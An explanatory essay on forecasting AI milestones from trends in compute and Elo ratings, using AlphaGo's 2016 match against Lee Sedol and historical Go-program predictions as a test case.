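# Forecasting AI milestones from training progress: the 2016 AlphaGo match as a test

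## Go, AlphaGo and the match with Lee Sedol

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014. Between 9 and 15 March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, and won four of them. No program had previously beaten a professional of the highest rank without a handicap. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that the result came a decade earlier than many had predicted.

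By early 2016, the computing power and playing strength of Go programs had been growing for years, and anyone could plot and extend those trends. Beating Lee Sedol, by contrast, was a milestone, an event that either happens or does not. To use a smooth trend to predict whether and when a milestone will occur, a forecaster needs a scale that measures both the program and the human, and a rule for converting the gap between them into odds. The forecaster also has to choose between the long-run trend, which is the improvement of the field's best programs over years, and the project trend, which is the improvement of one team's system over weeks or months. Outsiders at the time had plenty of data on the long-run trend but almost none on the project trend.

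The date a milestone is reached also depends on its wording. DeepMind billed Lee as the top player of the past decade, but in March 2016 most observers thought Ke Jie of China was the best in the world, and some rankings put Lee fourth, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*. The Seoul match fulfilled a forecast that a program would "beat a top professional in a match", but no program beat the world's number one in a match until May 2017, when a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie 3–0.

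### Ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points, called komi. The komi in the Lee match was 7.5 points, and the half point ruled out draws.

Go players traditionally describe strength by rank. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve. The amateur dan ranks come next, from 1 up to 7, and professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9. One amateur rank corresponds to about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board at the start, so a 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the time. Professional ranks are much closer together, at perhaps a quarter to a third of a stone each, so 1 dan and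 9 dan are only two or three stones apart. Ninth dan is the highest rank, and the best players in the world are a good deal stronger than an ordinary 9-dan.

Handicaps roughly showed how far computers trailed. Before AlphaGo, top professionals could give the best programs three stones and still win, according to the University of Alberta's course notes *AlphaGo*. Now humans receive the handicap. According to 观察者网's Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones against the program KataGo in July 2026 and won 2–1, which surprised most of the Go world.

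Elo ratings measure strength more finely. Every player has a number, and the rating gap (one player's rating minus the opponent's) predicts the share of the points that the player will win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.562, or 0.64. A gap of 200 points gives 1/1.316, or 0.76, and a gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 0.91. The two players' expected scores add up to 1. If draws cannot happen, a player's expected score is the probability of winning a game. In terms of odds, a 400-point gap makes the stronger player a 10-to-1 favourite, and another 400 points multiplies the odds by ten again. The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating gap. A player who wins 80% of games against an opponent is 400 × log10(0.8/0.2), or about 240 points, stronger.

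Only the difference between ratings is meaningful, so a rating of 3,000 on one list can't be compared with 3,000 on another unless common opponents connect the two lists. There is also no fixed conversion between stones and Elo points. A 1-kyu player should win 71% of even games against a 2-kyu under the European Go Federation's rating system and 83% under the American Go Association's. By the formula above, that one-rank difference is worth about 160 points in the European system and 280 in the American. The conversion also varies with level, because strong players turn a small advantage into a win more reliably than weak ones do.

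### How AlphaGo chose a move

Go has too many possible lines of play for any computer to solve it by checking them all. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) puts a typical game at about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions. From 2006 on, the better Go programs sampled the tree using a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. The program tries some lines, plays them to the end with quick, partly random moves, and spends more time on the moves that have been turning out well. AlphaGo kept this search and added two neural networks.

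The policy network takes a board position and gives each possible move a probability. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. Silver and Hassabis (2016) explain in *AlphaGo* that the policy network makes the search narrower, since the program can concentrate on a handful of likely moves, and the value network makes it shallower, since the program can judge a position without following it to the end of the game.

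During its thinking time AlphaGo repeated one cycle over and over:

1. Starting from the position on the board, it followed a path through the moves already in its search tree. At each fork it took the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average result of that move so far, and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. Likely moves therefore got early attention, and the bonus faded as visits piled up.
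2. At the end of the path it evaluated the position in two ways, once with the value network and once by having a much faster, cruder policy play the game out. It gave the two results equal weight. Once a position had enough visits, the program added the moves that could follow it to the tree.
3. It carried the result back up the path and updated the average and the visit count of every move along the way.

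When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

### How DeepMind trained it

DeepMind trained the first policy network to predict a player's next move, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong human players on an internet Go server. Silver and Hassabis report that it predicted the move correctly 57% of the time, compared with a previous record of 44%.

In the next stage, self-play, a copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure made the copy's moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. After more than a million games, the new network could win 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program, as Dean recounts. It did so without tree search, which Pachi used. It also won about 80% of its games against the imitation network from which it had started, which corresponds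 to the 240-point gap worked out above.

DeepMind trained the value network last. The improved policy network played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from a single position out of each game. DeepMind used only one position per game because a value network trained on many positions from the same 160,000 human games had largely memorised those games and did poorly on others.

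Surprisingly, the imitation network worked better inside the search than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a more varied set of promising moves, according to the University of Alberta notes. The finished program used the imitation network to propose moves and relied on self-play only for its value network. So a forecaster could not have added the policy network's 240-point gain to the strength of the whole program.

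### Training compute and playing compute

"Computing power" can mean either training compute, the total computation used to train a system, or playing compute, the computation the trained system uses to choose its moves during a game.

AlphaGo's imitation network took about four weeks to train on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). According to Wikipedia, AlphaGo had a rating of 2,890 when it ran on a single machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs, at two seconds a move. It reached 3,140 when it ran on many machines with a total of 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs. Both versions used the same trained networks, so the entire 250-point difference came from the extra compute used during play.

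By the Elo formula, a gap of 250 points means an expected score of 81%. In direct games the larger version beat the smaller one 77% of the time, which is fairly close given that those games ran at a slower pace. Increasing the hardware further, to 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, added only 28 points.

### From the first papers to the match in Seoul

DeepMind began working on Go around 2014. In December of that year, four researchers, including David Silver of DeepMind, published a paper on choosing Go moves with deep neural networks. By February 2015, a group at the University of Edinburgh had independently published similar work. An attentive outsider in the spring of 2015 could therefore know that the method had promise and that DeepMind was pursuing it. But nothing public pointed to a program of professional strength, and the best programs at the time played at about amateur 5-dan level.

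From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, in private at DeepMind's London office. It won the formal match 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap on a full-sized board. They also played five faster, informal games, of which Fan Hui won two. DeepMind withheld the news for 110 days to announce it alongside a paper in *Nature*. Outsiders who made forecasts about Go in November or December therefore did not know that a program had already beaten a professional.

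On 27 January 2016, outsiders learned about AlphaGo's design, training method, hardware and ratings, its result against Fan Hui, and the plan for a match with Lee Sedol in March, all at the same time. The information about the program described it as it was the previous October.

Some Go professionals noticed the gap. In press material from Google DeepMind (2016), dated 22 February, Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean national team, said that Lee Sedol would win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level, but that nobody could be sure how much it had improved since. Lee Changho, another 9-dan, reasoned that DeepMind would not have issued the challenge unless it thought it had a chance, though he still expected Lee Sedol to win. DeepMind's decision to issue the challenge was sensible evidence that a chart of past ratings would leave out. Lee Sedol himself was confident of winning,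 "at least this time".

Before the match, the public had only one data point on the project's progress, which was not enough to estimate a trend. DeepMind did not publish a rating for the March version until 2017. It was 3,739, compared with 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui.

The games in Seoul were played without a handicap. Each side had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. The players were to complete all five games whatever the score. Every game ended in a resignation. The colours and move counts below come from Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*.

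| Game | Date (March 2016) | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
| 2 | 10 | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 | Black | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

Outsiders had lacked a second data point on AlphaGo's strength, and the first game gave them a rough one when the professional Cho Hanseung remarked that AlphaGo had improved greatly since October. AlphaGo clinched the match by winning the third game. The commentators An Younggil, an 8-dan player, and David Ormerod then concluded that it was stronger than any known human player, but Lee won the fourth game the next day.

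People inside DeepMind had far more information than the public, but a statement on Google's blog after the match said the 4–1 result had surprised everyone, including them. Outsiders still didn't know what hardware the program had run on, which a forecaster would have wanted to know. Reports at the time said it used about as much computing power to play as it had in October, though *The Economist* gave a somewhat higher figure of 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. In May 2016 Google revealed that AlphaGo had used a chip of Google's own design, the tensor processing unit, in the match.

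## Choosing what to extrapolate: computing power, rating or win rate

A forecaster in 2015 could have plotted the computing power of Go programs, their ratings, or their win rates against a strong human. Whether progress looks exponential depends on the measure. If computing power doubles at regular intervals, it grows exponentially, but the ratings of the same programs may rise in a straight line, and their win rates may follow an S-shaped curve.

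### Is a straight line in Elo really exponential?

The computer scientist Ed Felten took up this problem in 2018 in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Earlier in the series, he had argued that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose in a remarkably straight line for several decades, even though computer speed and algorithms were improving exponentially. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo means exponential growth in quality.

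Felten accepted the mathematics behind the objection. Exponentiating a player's Elo rating gives a second rating, which Felten called ExpElo, that predicts results from the ratio of two players' ratings instead of the difference. If ExpElo is 10^(rating/400), a player who leads by 400 Elo points has ten times the opponent's ExpElo, and both scales give odds of 10 to 1. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year, roughly the historical rate in chess, improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in ExpElo, by 33% a year. Game results can't show which scale is better, because both make the same predictions. Any measure can be converted this way, since exponentiating a straight line gives an exponential curve and taking the logarithm reverses it.

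Felten therefore had to argue that Elo is the more natural of the two. Arpad Elo proposed the system long before anyone was arguing about AI, and chess officials adopted it. The US Chess Federation also divides players into classes that are each 200 Elo points wide. This is decent evidence that Elo matches how chess players think about strength, but Go players have their own traditional scale, the handicap stone, which has at least as good a claim to being natural. Since a stone is not worth a fixed number of Elo points, progress that is linear on one scale may not be linear on the other.

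A commenter, Sami Liedes, objected that players can only be ranked from worst to best, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate is not evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this was arguably true for chess, but that many other AI tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

Felten probably conceded too much for the purpose of forecasting a match. Games provide win rates as well as an ordering. A player who beats an opponent 51% of the time and one who does so 91% of the time both rank higher than that opponent, but the second is much more likely to win any given game. A scale that predicts win rates is useful for forecasting whether or not it measures intelligence.

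Elo's predictions can still fail. The formula assumes that strengths add up, so that A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C determine A's advantage over C. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) gives a counterexample in which A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. A is the best player, since A beats each of the others more often than not. But if all three play each other equally often, B collects more points than A by beating C so often, and Elo gives B the highest rating.

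Real players can also form loops in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites examples among Go programs and in human chess. A program's rating from games against other programs may therefore mispredict its results against a human.

### From computing power to win rate

Forecasters usually connect computing power to playing strength with this relation:

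rating = a + b × log2(compute)

Here b is the number of Elo points gained each time compute doubles, and a is the rating at one unit of compute. A tenfold increase is 3.32 doublings, so it adds 3.32 × b points. According to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), IBM's engineers used the same idea long before AlphaGo. When planning the hardware for Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, they assumed a gain of 200 points for every tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling.

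Suppose a program gains 100 points each time its compute doubles, which happens every year, and it starts 800 points below a human whose strength does not change. "Strength" in the table is ExpElo, with the human set to 1.

| Year | Compute | Rating gap to the human | Strength | Expected score against the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | −600 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 4 | 16 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
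| 6 | 64 | −200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 8 | 256 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 12 | 4,096 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 14 | 16,384 | +600 | 32 | 97% |
| 16 | 65,536 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The rating rises by 100 points every year, but the win rate barely moves at first. It gains 2 percentage points in the first two years and 26 in the two years before the program draws level. Someone who followed only the results would see the program lose almost every game for four years, then go from winning one game in four to winning three in four between years 6 and 10. A milestone can therefore look sudden even when the underlying trend is smooth.

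Extrapolating the win rate would be a serious mistake here. A straight line through the win rates in years 0 and 4 reaches 50% in about year 24, but the program gets there in year 8. A straight line through the ratings gives the right year, as long as the forecaster knows the human's rating on the same scale.

The win rate is just as uninformative once the program is far ahead. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out that a win rate can't exceed 100%, while the underlying strength may grow indefinitely in a game without draws. They use this to explain why people disagree about whether extra compute gives a lasting advantage. Chess programs may keep improving for many more orders of magnitude of compute, but any budget smartphone can already beat the world champion. The later part of the rating curve is therefore useful for comparing two programs, but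 not for judging whether a computer can beat the best human.

### How well the relation holds

The cleanest evidence comes from training many programs by the same method with different amounts of compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) did this for Hex, a game in which two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that learns a game entirely from self-play guided by tree search. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. The most training compute used for a network ranged from about 10^12 operations on the smallest board to 10^17 on the largest.

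Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had each pair play 1,024 games, and calculated their Elo ratings. To fix the scale, Jones gave a rating of zero to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of training compute was flat near random play, then climbed linearly with the logarithm of compute, and levelled off at perfect play. During the climb, the rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, or 150 per doubling. Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones well.

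The straight line joins the best programs at each level of compute, and these programs use networks of different sizes. Each training run followed an S-curve and levelled off. A forecaster who watched one network's rating flatten could wrongly conclude that the whole approach had reached its limit, when a larger network would have continued the line.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players rotate a quarter of the board every turn and try to line up five pieces. They also used AlphaZero, with networks 4 to 256 neurons wide, and trained each configuration six times. Ratings again rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute until the programs approached perfect play.

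Neumann and Gros express their slope as a power law. If each player has a strength γ, and the expected score is γ1/(γ1 + γ2), then the Elo rating is 400 × log10(γ), so γ is Felten's ExpElo under another name. A rating that rises by c points per tenfold increase in compute means that

γ ∝ compute^(c/400)

For both games the exponent was 0.55, which means 220 points per tenfold increase, or 66 per doubling. That is less than half the slope for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference but suggest it may come from the games themselves or from keeping the networks' depth constant. They also warn that better-tuned training could change the exponent, and they consider the existence of a power law more significant than the exponent's value.

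In later work, the upward trend sometimes reversed. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained AlphaZero on checkers and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Ratings rose steadily with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware networks had not reached perfect play, because programs with different training settings earned higher ratings. In both games pieces leave the board, so many games end in the same few positions. The largest Oware networks became better at these easy endings and worse at the openings, where good judgement matters more. Go games do not converge on a small set of endings, so this failure may not apply to Go. But a forecaster who saw only the rising part of the curve could not have predicted the reversal.

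The most direct test of extrapolation comes from single-player video games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs on Starpilot and Craftax and simulated contests by comparing two programs' scores on the same 1,024 levels. They fitted a line to the ratings from runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and used it to predict the ratings of larger runs. With ten times the compute, the forecast was 41 rating points too high in Starpilot and 44 too low in Craftax. With a hundred times the compute, it was 80 points too high in Starpilot and 81 too high in Craftax, equivalent to about 11 percentage points of win rate. Extrapolating the raw game score was much less accurate.

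An error of 80 points is small over that range, but the Craftax result also shows that a trend can start to flatten unnoticed. By Zheng and colleagues' figures, the last tenfold increase added about 100 points, less than half of what the fitted slope implied.

A simple theory of why ratings might follow the logarithm of compute treats each player as making a number of independent random attempts and keeping the best one. A player who makes twice as many attempts as the other is twice as likely to have the best attempt overall, and so wins two thirds of the time. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that best-of-n sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in attempts, whatever the distribution of their quality. Jones noticed that Hex programs behaved roughly like this, although the measured slope is somewhat steeper. The slopes of about 220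 to 240 in the other games suggest that the theory is at best a partial explanation.

Historical data are messier, because programs written in different years differ in much more than their hardware. Thompson and colleagues collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and for Go programs from 1990 on. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in the chess ratings but only 49% in Go. A typical Go program was 396 points away from the fitted line, which is equivalent to more than five doublings of computing power. Methods also improved as hardware did, so some of the gain attributed to computing power probably came from better methods. The data include AlphaGo, so no forecaster could have made this fit before the match.

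| Source | Programs | Compute | Elo per tenfold | Elo per doubling | Expected score with twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | Training | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | Training | 220 | 66 | 59% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Starpilot | Training | 241 | 73 | 60% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | Training | 224 | 67 | 60% |
| Thompson and colleagues | Historical chess | Playing | 242 | 73 | 60% |
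| Thompson and colleagues | Historical Go | Playing | 246 | 74 | 60% |
| Liu and colleagues | Best of n attempts (theory) | Attempts | 400 | 120 | 67% |

A forecast depends heavily on which slope is used. A program rated 800 points below a human needs about 40 times as much compute to catch up if its rating rises 500 points with each tenfold increase in compute, and about 4,300 times as much if it rises 220.

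The kind of compute used in the formula also matters. More compute during play made AlphaGo stronger without further training. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a single trained network that rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Jones found that in Hex, ten times more training compute allowed about fifteen times less compute during play at the same strength.

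### The ceiling set by perfect play

Ratings cannot rise forever in a game where perfect play is possible. In the Princeton CITP post, Felten estimated how close chess programs were to the limit by imagining a match between a very strong player, Alice, and God, who always makes the best move. If Alice makes a mistake on 1% of her moves and a game lasts 50 moves a side, she averages one mistake every two games. She scores 50% on average in the half of her games without a mistake and at worst loses all the others, so she scores at least 25% overall. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25% is 191 points weaker than the opponent, so God's rating cannot be more than about 200 points above Alice's.

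Felten estimated the "Rating of God" at around 3,600, based on research on error rates by the computer scientist Ken Regan and others. The program Stockfish was then rated about 3,400 and AlphaZero perhaps 3,500, which would give AlphaZero an expected score of 36% against God. With ratings growing by 50 points a year, Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years on either scale.

Thompson and colleagues give Stockfish a rating of 3,547 in July 2021. That would be a gain of about 40 points a year since Felten's post, not much slower than before, and the rating is still below the supposed ceiling. But the two figures may come from different rating lists, so they are weak evidence about whether growth was slowing.

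The ceiling set by perfect play matters to a forecast about beating humans only if it lies close to the human level. In Hex, Connect Four and Pentago, the researchers could check their programs against perfect or near-perfect play and see where the trend ended. Nobody can do that for Go on a full-sized board, but the ceiling is clearly well above the best humans. Thompson and colleagues rate AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, at 5,135, and Shin Jin-seo at 3,800. A trend could therefore be extended to Lee Sedol's level without hitting the ceiling.

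### Why growth in training compute is not enough

Training compute is attractive to extrapolate because outsiders can estimate it from published details. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated it for well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero. Where possible, the researchers counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilization rate. They aimed to be within a factor of two or three of the true figure.

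By this estimate, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year, for a total increase of more than 300,000-fold. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled about every two years. Someone who extended the older trend in 2012 would have underestimated compute by a factor of tens of thousands within six years, so trends in inputs can break as well.

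Cost also limited how long the faster trend could last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because chips were getting cheaper much more slowly than training runs were growing. At that rate, the cost would rise from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero to $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five or six years. Allowing for different budgets and a possible breakthrough in hardware, Carey estimated that the trend could continue for at most another 3.5 to 10 years. In 2026 Fogelson and colleagues, citing the research group Epoch AI, still described the growth of compute at the frontier as exponential, but noted that it will continue only if revenue grows fast enough to pay for it.

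Even a perfect forecast of training compute would not be enough to predict when a program will beat a human. Compute is one of three inputs that OpenAI's analysis lists, along with data and better algorithms. Carey had to assume "an equally efficient algorithm" to get from an amount of compute to a level of ability. In a board game, the slope b links compute to ability, but someone has to measure it.

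The forecast depends heavily on both the doubling time of compute and the rating points gained per doubling. Suppose a program is 800 points behind a human. At OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, it would catch up in about three years with the historical Go slope of 74 points per doubling, or a year and a half with the Hex slope of 150. At the older doubling time of two years, it would take about 22 or 11 years. These estimates assume that Go projects increase their compute as quickly as the largest AI experiments, which may not be true.

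A forecaster in early 2016 had neither OpenAI's growth rate nor a slope relating training compute to playing strength. Jones described the 2021 Hex study as the first work on scaling laws for programs that learn by playing one another. The rules of thumb available before then, like Deep Blue's, came from hand-written programs and described the gain from using faster hardware during play.

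## Extending the long-run trend of Go programs

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) found that Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades, and that faster hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain. The best programs at the time needed a handicap of about four stones against top professionals. The simplest forecast assumes that programs keep gaining one stone a year, which would have them catch up in about 2017, a year after the match in Seoul.

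Hardly anyone seems to have published that subtraction. Before October 2015, people who predicted when the milestone would be reached gave dates from 2015 to about 2024. Those who extrapolated disagreed more about how far the programs still had to go than about the rate of progress.

### Three records of progress

The evidence from the 1980s and 1990s is thin. Programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, and Grace had to rely partly on estimates by David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go and warned that the early data were poor. The most reliable figures come from the Ing Foundation, which ran a yearly computer tournament until 2000 and had the winner play three young players, in later years trainee professionals of about amateur 6-dan strength. Programs won these challenges with handicaps of 17 stones in 1991, 15 and 13 in 1995, and 11 in 1997. They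 then failed at nine stones three years in a row, and none won the 40 million Taiwanese dollars offered for an even match.

The stall ended when Monte Carlo tree search arrived in 2006. Programs then earned ranks on KGS, an internet server where people play rated games. Zen, a leading Japanese program, was ranked 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in February 2012, according to a blog post by Chris Ball that Leitl (2012) reposted in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*. Ball saw "no principled reason" to expect the improvement to stop. A fast-playing version of Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012, but no program reached 7 dan until January 2016.

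The third record is Nick Wedd's list of games between people and programs at computer-go.info. Its advantage is that it measures programs directly against professionals. In August 2008 MoGo beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones. In March 2012 Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9-dan, with four stones and by 20 points, according to American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). Three years later, four stones was still the smallest handicap with which a program had beaten a 9-dan.

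Wedd listed the weaknesses in these data. The human ranks came from national systems and servers that differ considerably, and the program in a given game might have been a grade or so weaker than the best at the time. Hardware also varied widely. MoGo won in 2008 on a supercomputer with 3,200 cores, while Zen beat Takemiya on four PCs.

People could also learn and exploit a program's habits. In 1995, two of three trainee professionals gave the program HandTalk 13 stones and lost. Three years later, Jean-loup Gailly, an amateur about ten ranks weaker than the trainees, spent many games looking for HandTalk's weaknesses, then gave it at least 17 stones and won. Monte Carlo programs are harder to exploit because their play is partly random.

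### Who forecast what

Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would overtake humans in four years. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage described this forecast in a blog post of 28 February 2016, shortly before the match in Seoul, and judged it to be one year off (Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*).

Ordinary Go players also trusted the trend. Zen reached 6 dan in March 2012. In the Life in 19x19 forum thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, yoyoma (2012) then asked how long a program would take to become a consistent 7 dan. Of 27 voters, 22 said less than two years. One member explicitly extrapolated from Zen's progress and predicted September 2012 for a version playing at a slower pace. It took three years and ten months for a program to reach 7 dan at all, and no voter had chosen the option covering three to five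 years.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that Go programs had been improving by about one dan a year and that, if this continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. He started from the program Zen's 6-dan rank in 2012, so his forecast implies a date between 2022 and 2024.

Other forecasts were expert judgements with no calculation behind them. The best-known came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and pioneered Monte Carlo tree search. In May 2014, after Crazy Stone had beaten a 9-dan professional with a four-stone handicap, a *Wired* reporter asked him when a machine would win without one. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had made a similar guess in 2007. His date turned out to be about right, but he had a poor model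 of how the milestone would come about. He expected the winning program to use the kind of search that had worked in chess, and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would matter much.

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that July that the progress of Go programs had slowed over the past few years. They still believed that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, but gave no date. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, a games researcher at the University of Alberta, where Schaeffer and Müller also worked, when a program would be superhuman at Go. Bowling said five years at most.

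| Forecaster | Date | Method | Forecast | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita | 2011 | Extrapolation | About 2015 | About a year early |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Extrapolation | About 2022–2024 | Six to eight years late |
| Coulom | 2014 | Judgement | About 2024 | About eight years late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 2014 | Judgement | "Eventually" | Cannot be scored |
| Bowling | 2015 | Judgement | By early 2020 | Correct, as an upper limit |

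Brundage argued that research on technology forecasting favours extrapolation over intuition, and that the few extrapolations made for Go "weren't that far off". Yamashita's extrapolation supports this, but Bostrom's was nearly as late as Coulom's guess, and the forum's was far too early. Bowling's answer of at most five years was better than any of them. However, a maximum is easier to get right than a single date, and Brundage published the answer only after the news of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

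Brundage made a stronger point when he noted that nobody had rigorously surveyed expert opinion on Go. The common claim that experts thought the milestone was a decade away is based on the opinions of a few people, mostly Coulom.

### How far was 6 dan from the world champion?

Bostrom assumed about the same rate of progress as Grace had found, but arrived at a much later date than Grace's figures imply because he assumed a larger gap between Zen and the champion. A decade at one dan a year puts the champion ten ranks above Zen. Bostrom did not show the arithmetic, but he may have counted one step from amateur 6 dan to 7 dan and then nine professional grades, treating each as equal to an amateur grade. Professional grades are much smaller than amateur ones, and Zen's win over Takemiya in 2012 had already suggested a gap of about four stones, which programs gaining one stone a year would close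 in 2016.

To put every game on one graph, Wedd had to assume how amateur grades, professional grades and handicaps relate. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, Wedd took one amateur grade to be worth one stone and one professional grade a third of a stone. Wedd set professional 1 dan equal to amateur 6⅓ dan, which makes professional 9 dan equal to amateur 9 dan, and counted a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½ stones. Wedd also assumed that a stone is worth the same at every level of play.

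All of these are reasonable, but a forecast depends on them. For example, KGS ranks are harder to earn than American ranks with the same number, so a program's dan rank depends on who awarded it. Professionals also keep their rank for life. Takemiya was 61 and well past his best when he lost to Zen, so a program that was only as strong as he was then would still have been some way short of Lee Sedol.

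Using Elo ratings would not have solved the problem, because the value of a stone in Elo points varies with playing level. If a stone is worth 160 points at one level and 280 at a higher one, a program that gains 160 points a year will gain one stone a year at the lower level but only 0.57 of a stone at the higher one. A forecaster therefore has to choose which scale to use to extend the trend before seeing what it predicts.

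The Elo data also had a gap, because the programs' own rating server, CGOS, was closed from 2012 to 2015. Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) shows slow progress up to 2012 and a big jump in 2016, with no ratings in between. CGOS rated programs against other programs, so its scale had no direct link to human ratings.

### Two fitting windows, two dates

Wedd's record and conversion rules are enough to show how much the choice of years matters. The calculation below is a reconstruction made in hindsight, but it uses only games played before October 2015. For each year it takes the program's win that implies the smallest distance from a professional 9-dan:

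distance = (handicap − ½) + (9 − the opponent's professional dan) / 3

| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Distance from 9 dan, in stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4 dan | 7 | 8.2 |
| 2009 | MoGo | 9 dan | 7 | 6.5 |
| 2010 | Zen | 4 dan | 6 | 7.2 |
| 2011 | Zen | 6 dan | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2012 | Zen | 9 dan | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | 9 dan | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | 9 dan | 4 | 3.5 |
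| 2015 | DolBaram | 9 dan | 4 | 3.5 |

A least-squares line through 2008 to 2012 falls by 1.03 stones a year, almost exactly Grace's rate, and reaches zero in 2016. A line through 2011 to 2015 falls by only 0.4 stones a year and reaches zero in about 2023. A line through all eight years falls by 0.72 stones a year and reaches zero in about 2019. The data from 2012 to 2015 alone show no progress, so they give no date.

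Assumptions about scale matter more when the trend is slower. If Lee Sedol was one stone stronger than an ordinary 9-dan, the date when the first line reaches his level is delayed by a year, to 2017, and the second line's date is delayed by two and a half years, to 2025. Single games have less effect on the dates. MoGo's 2009 win was its only one in four games against that opponent, and replacing it with the next best result of that year moves the first line's date by about six months.

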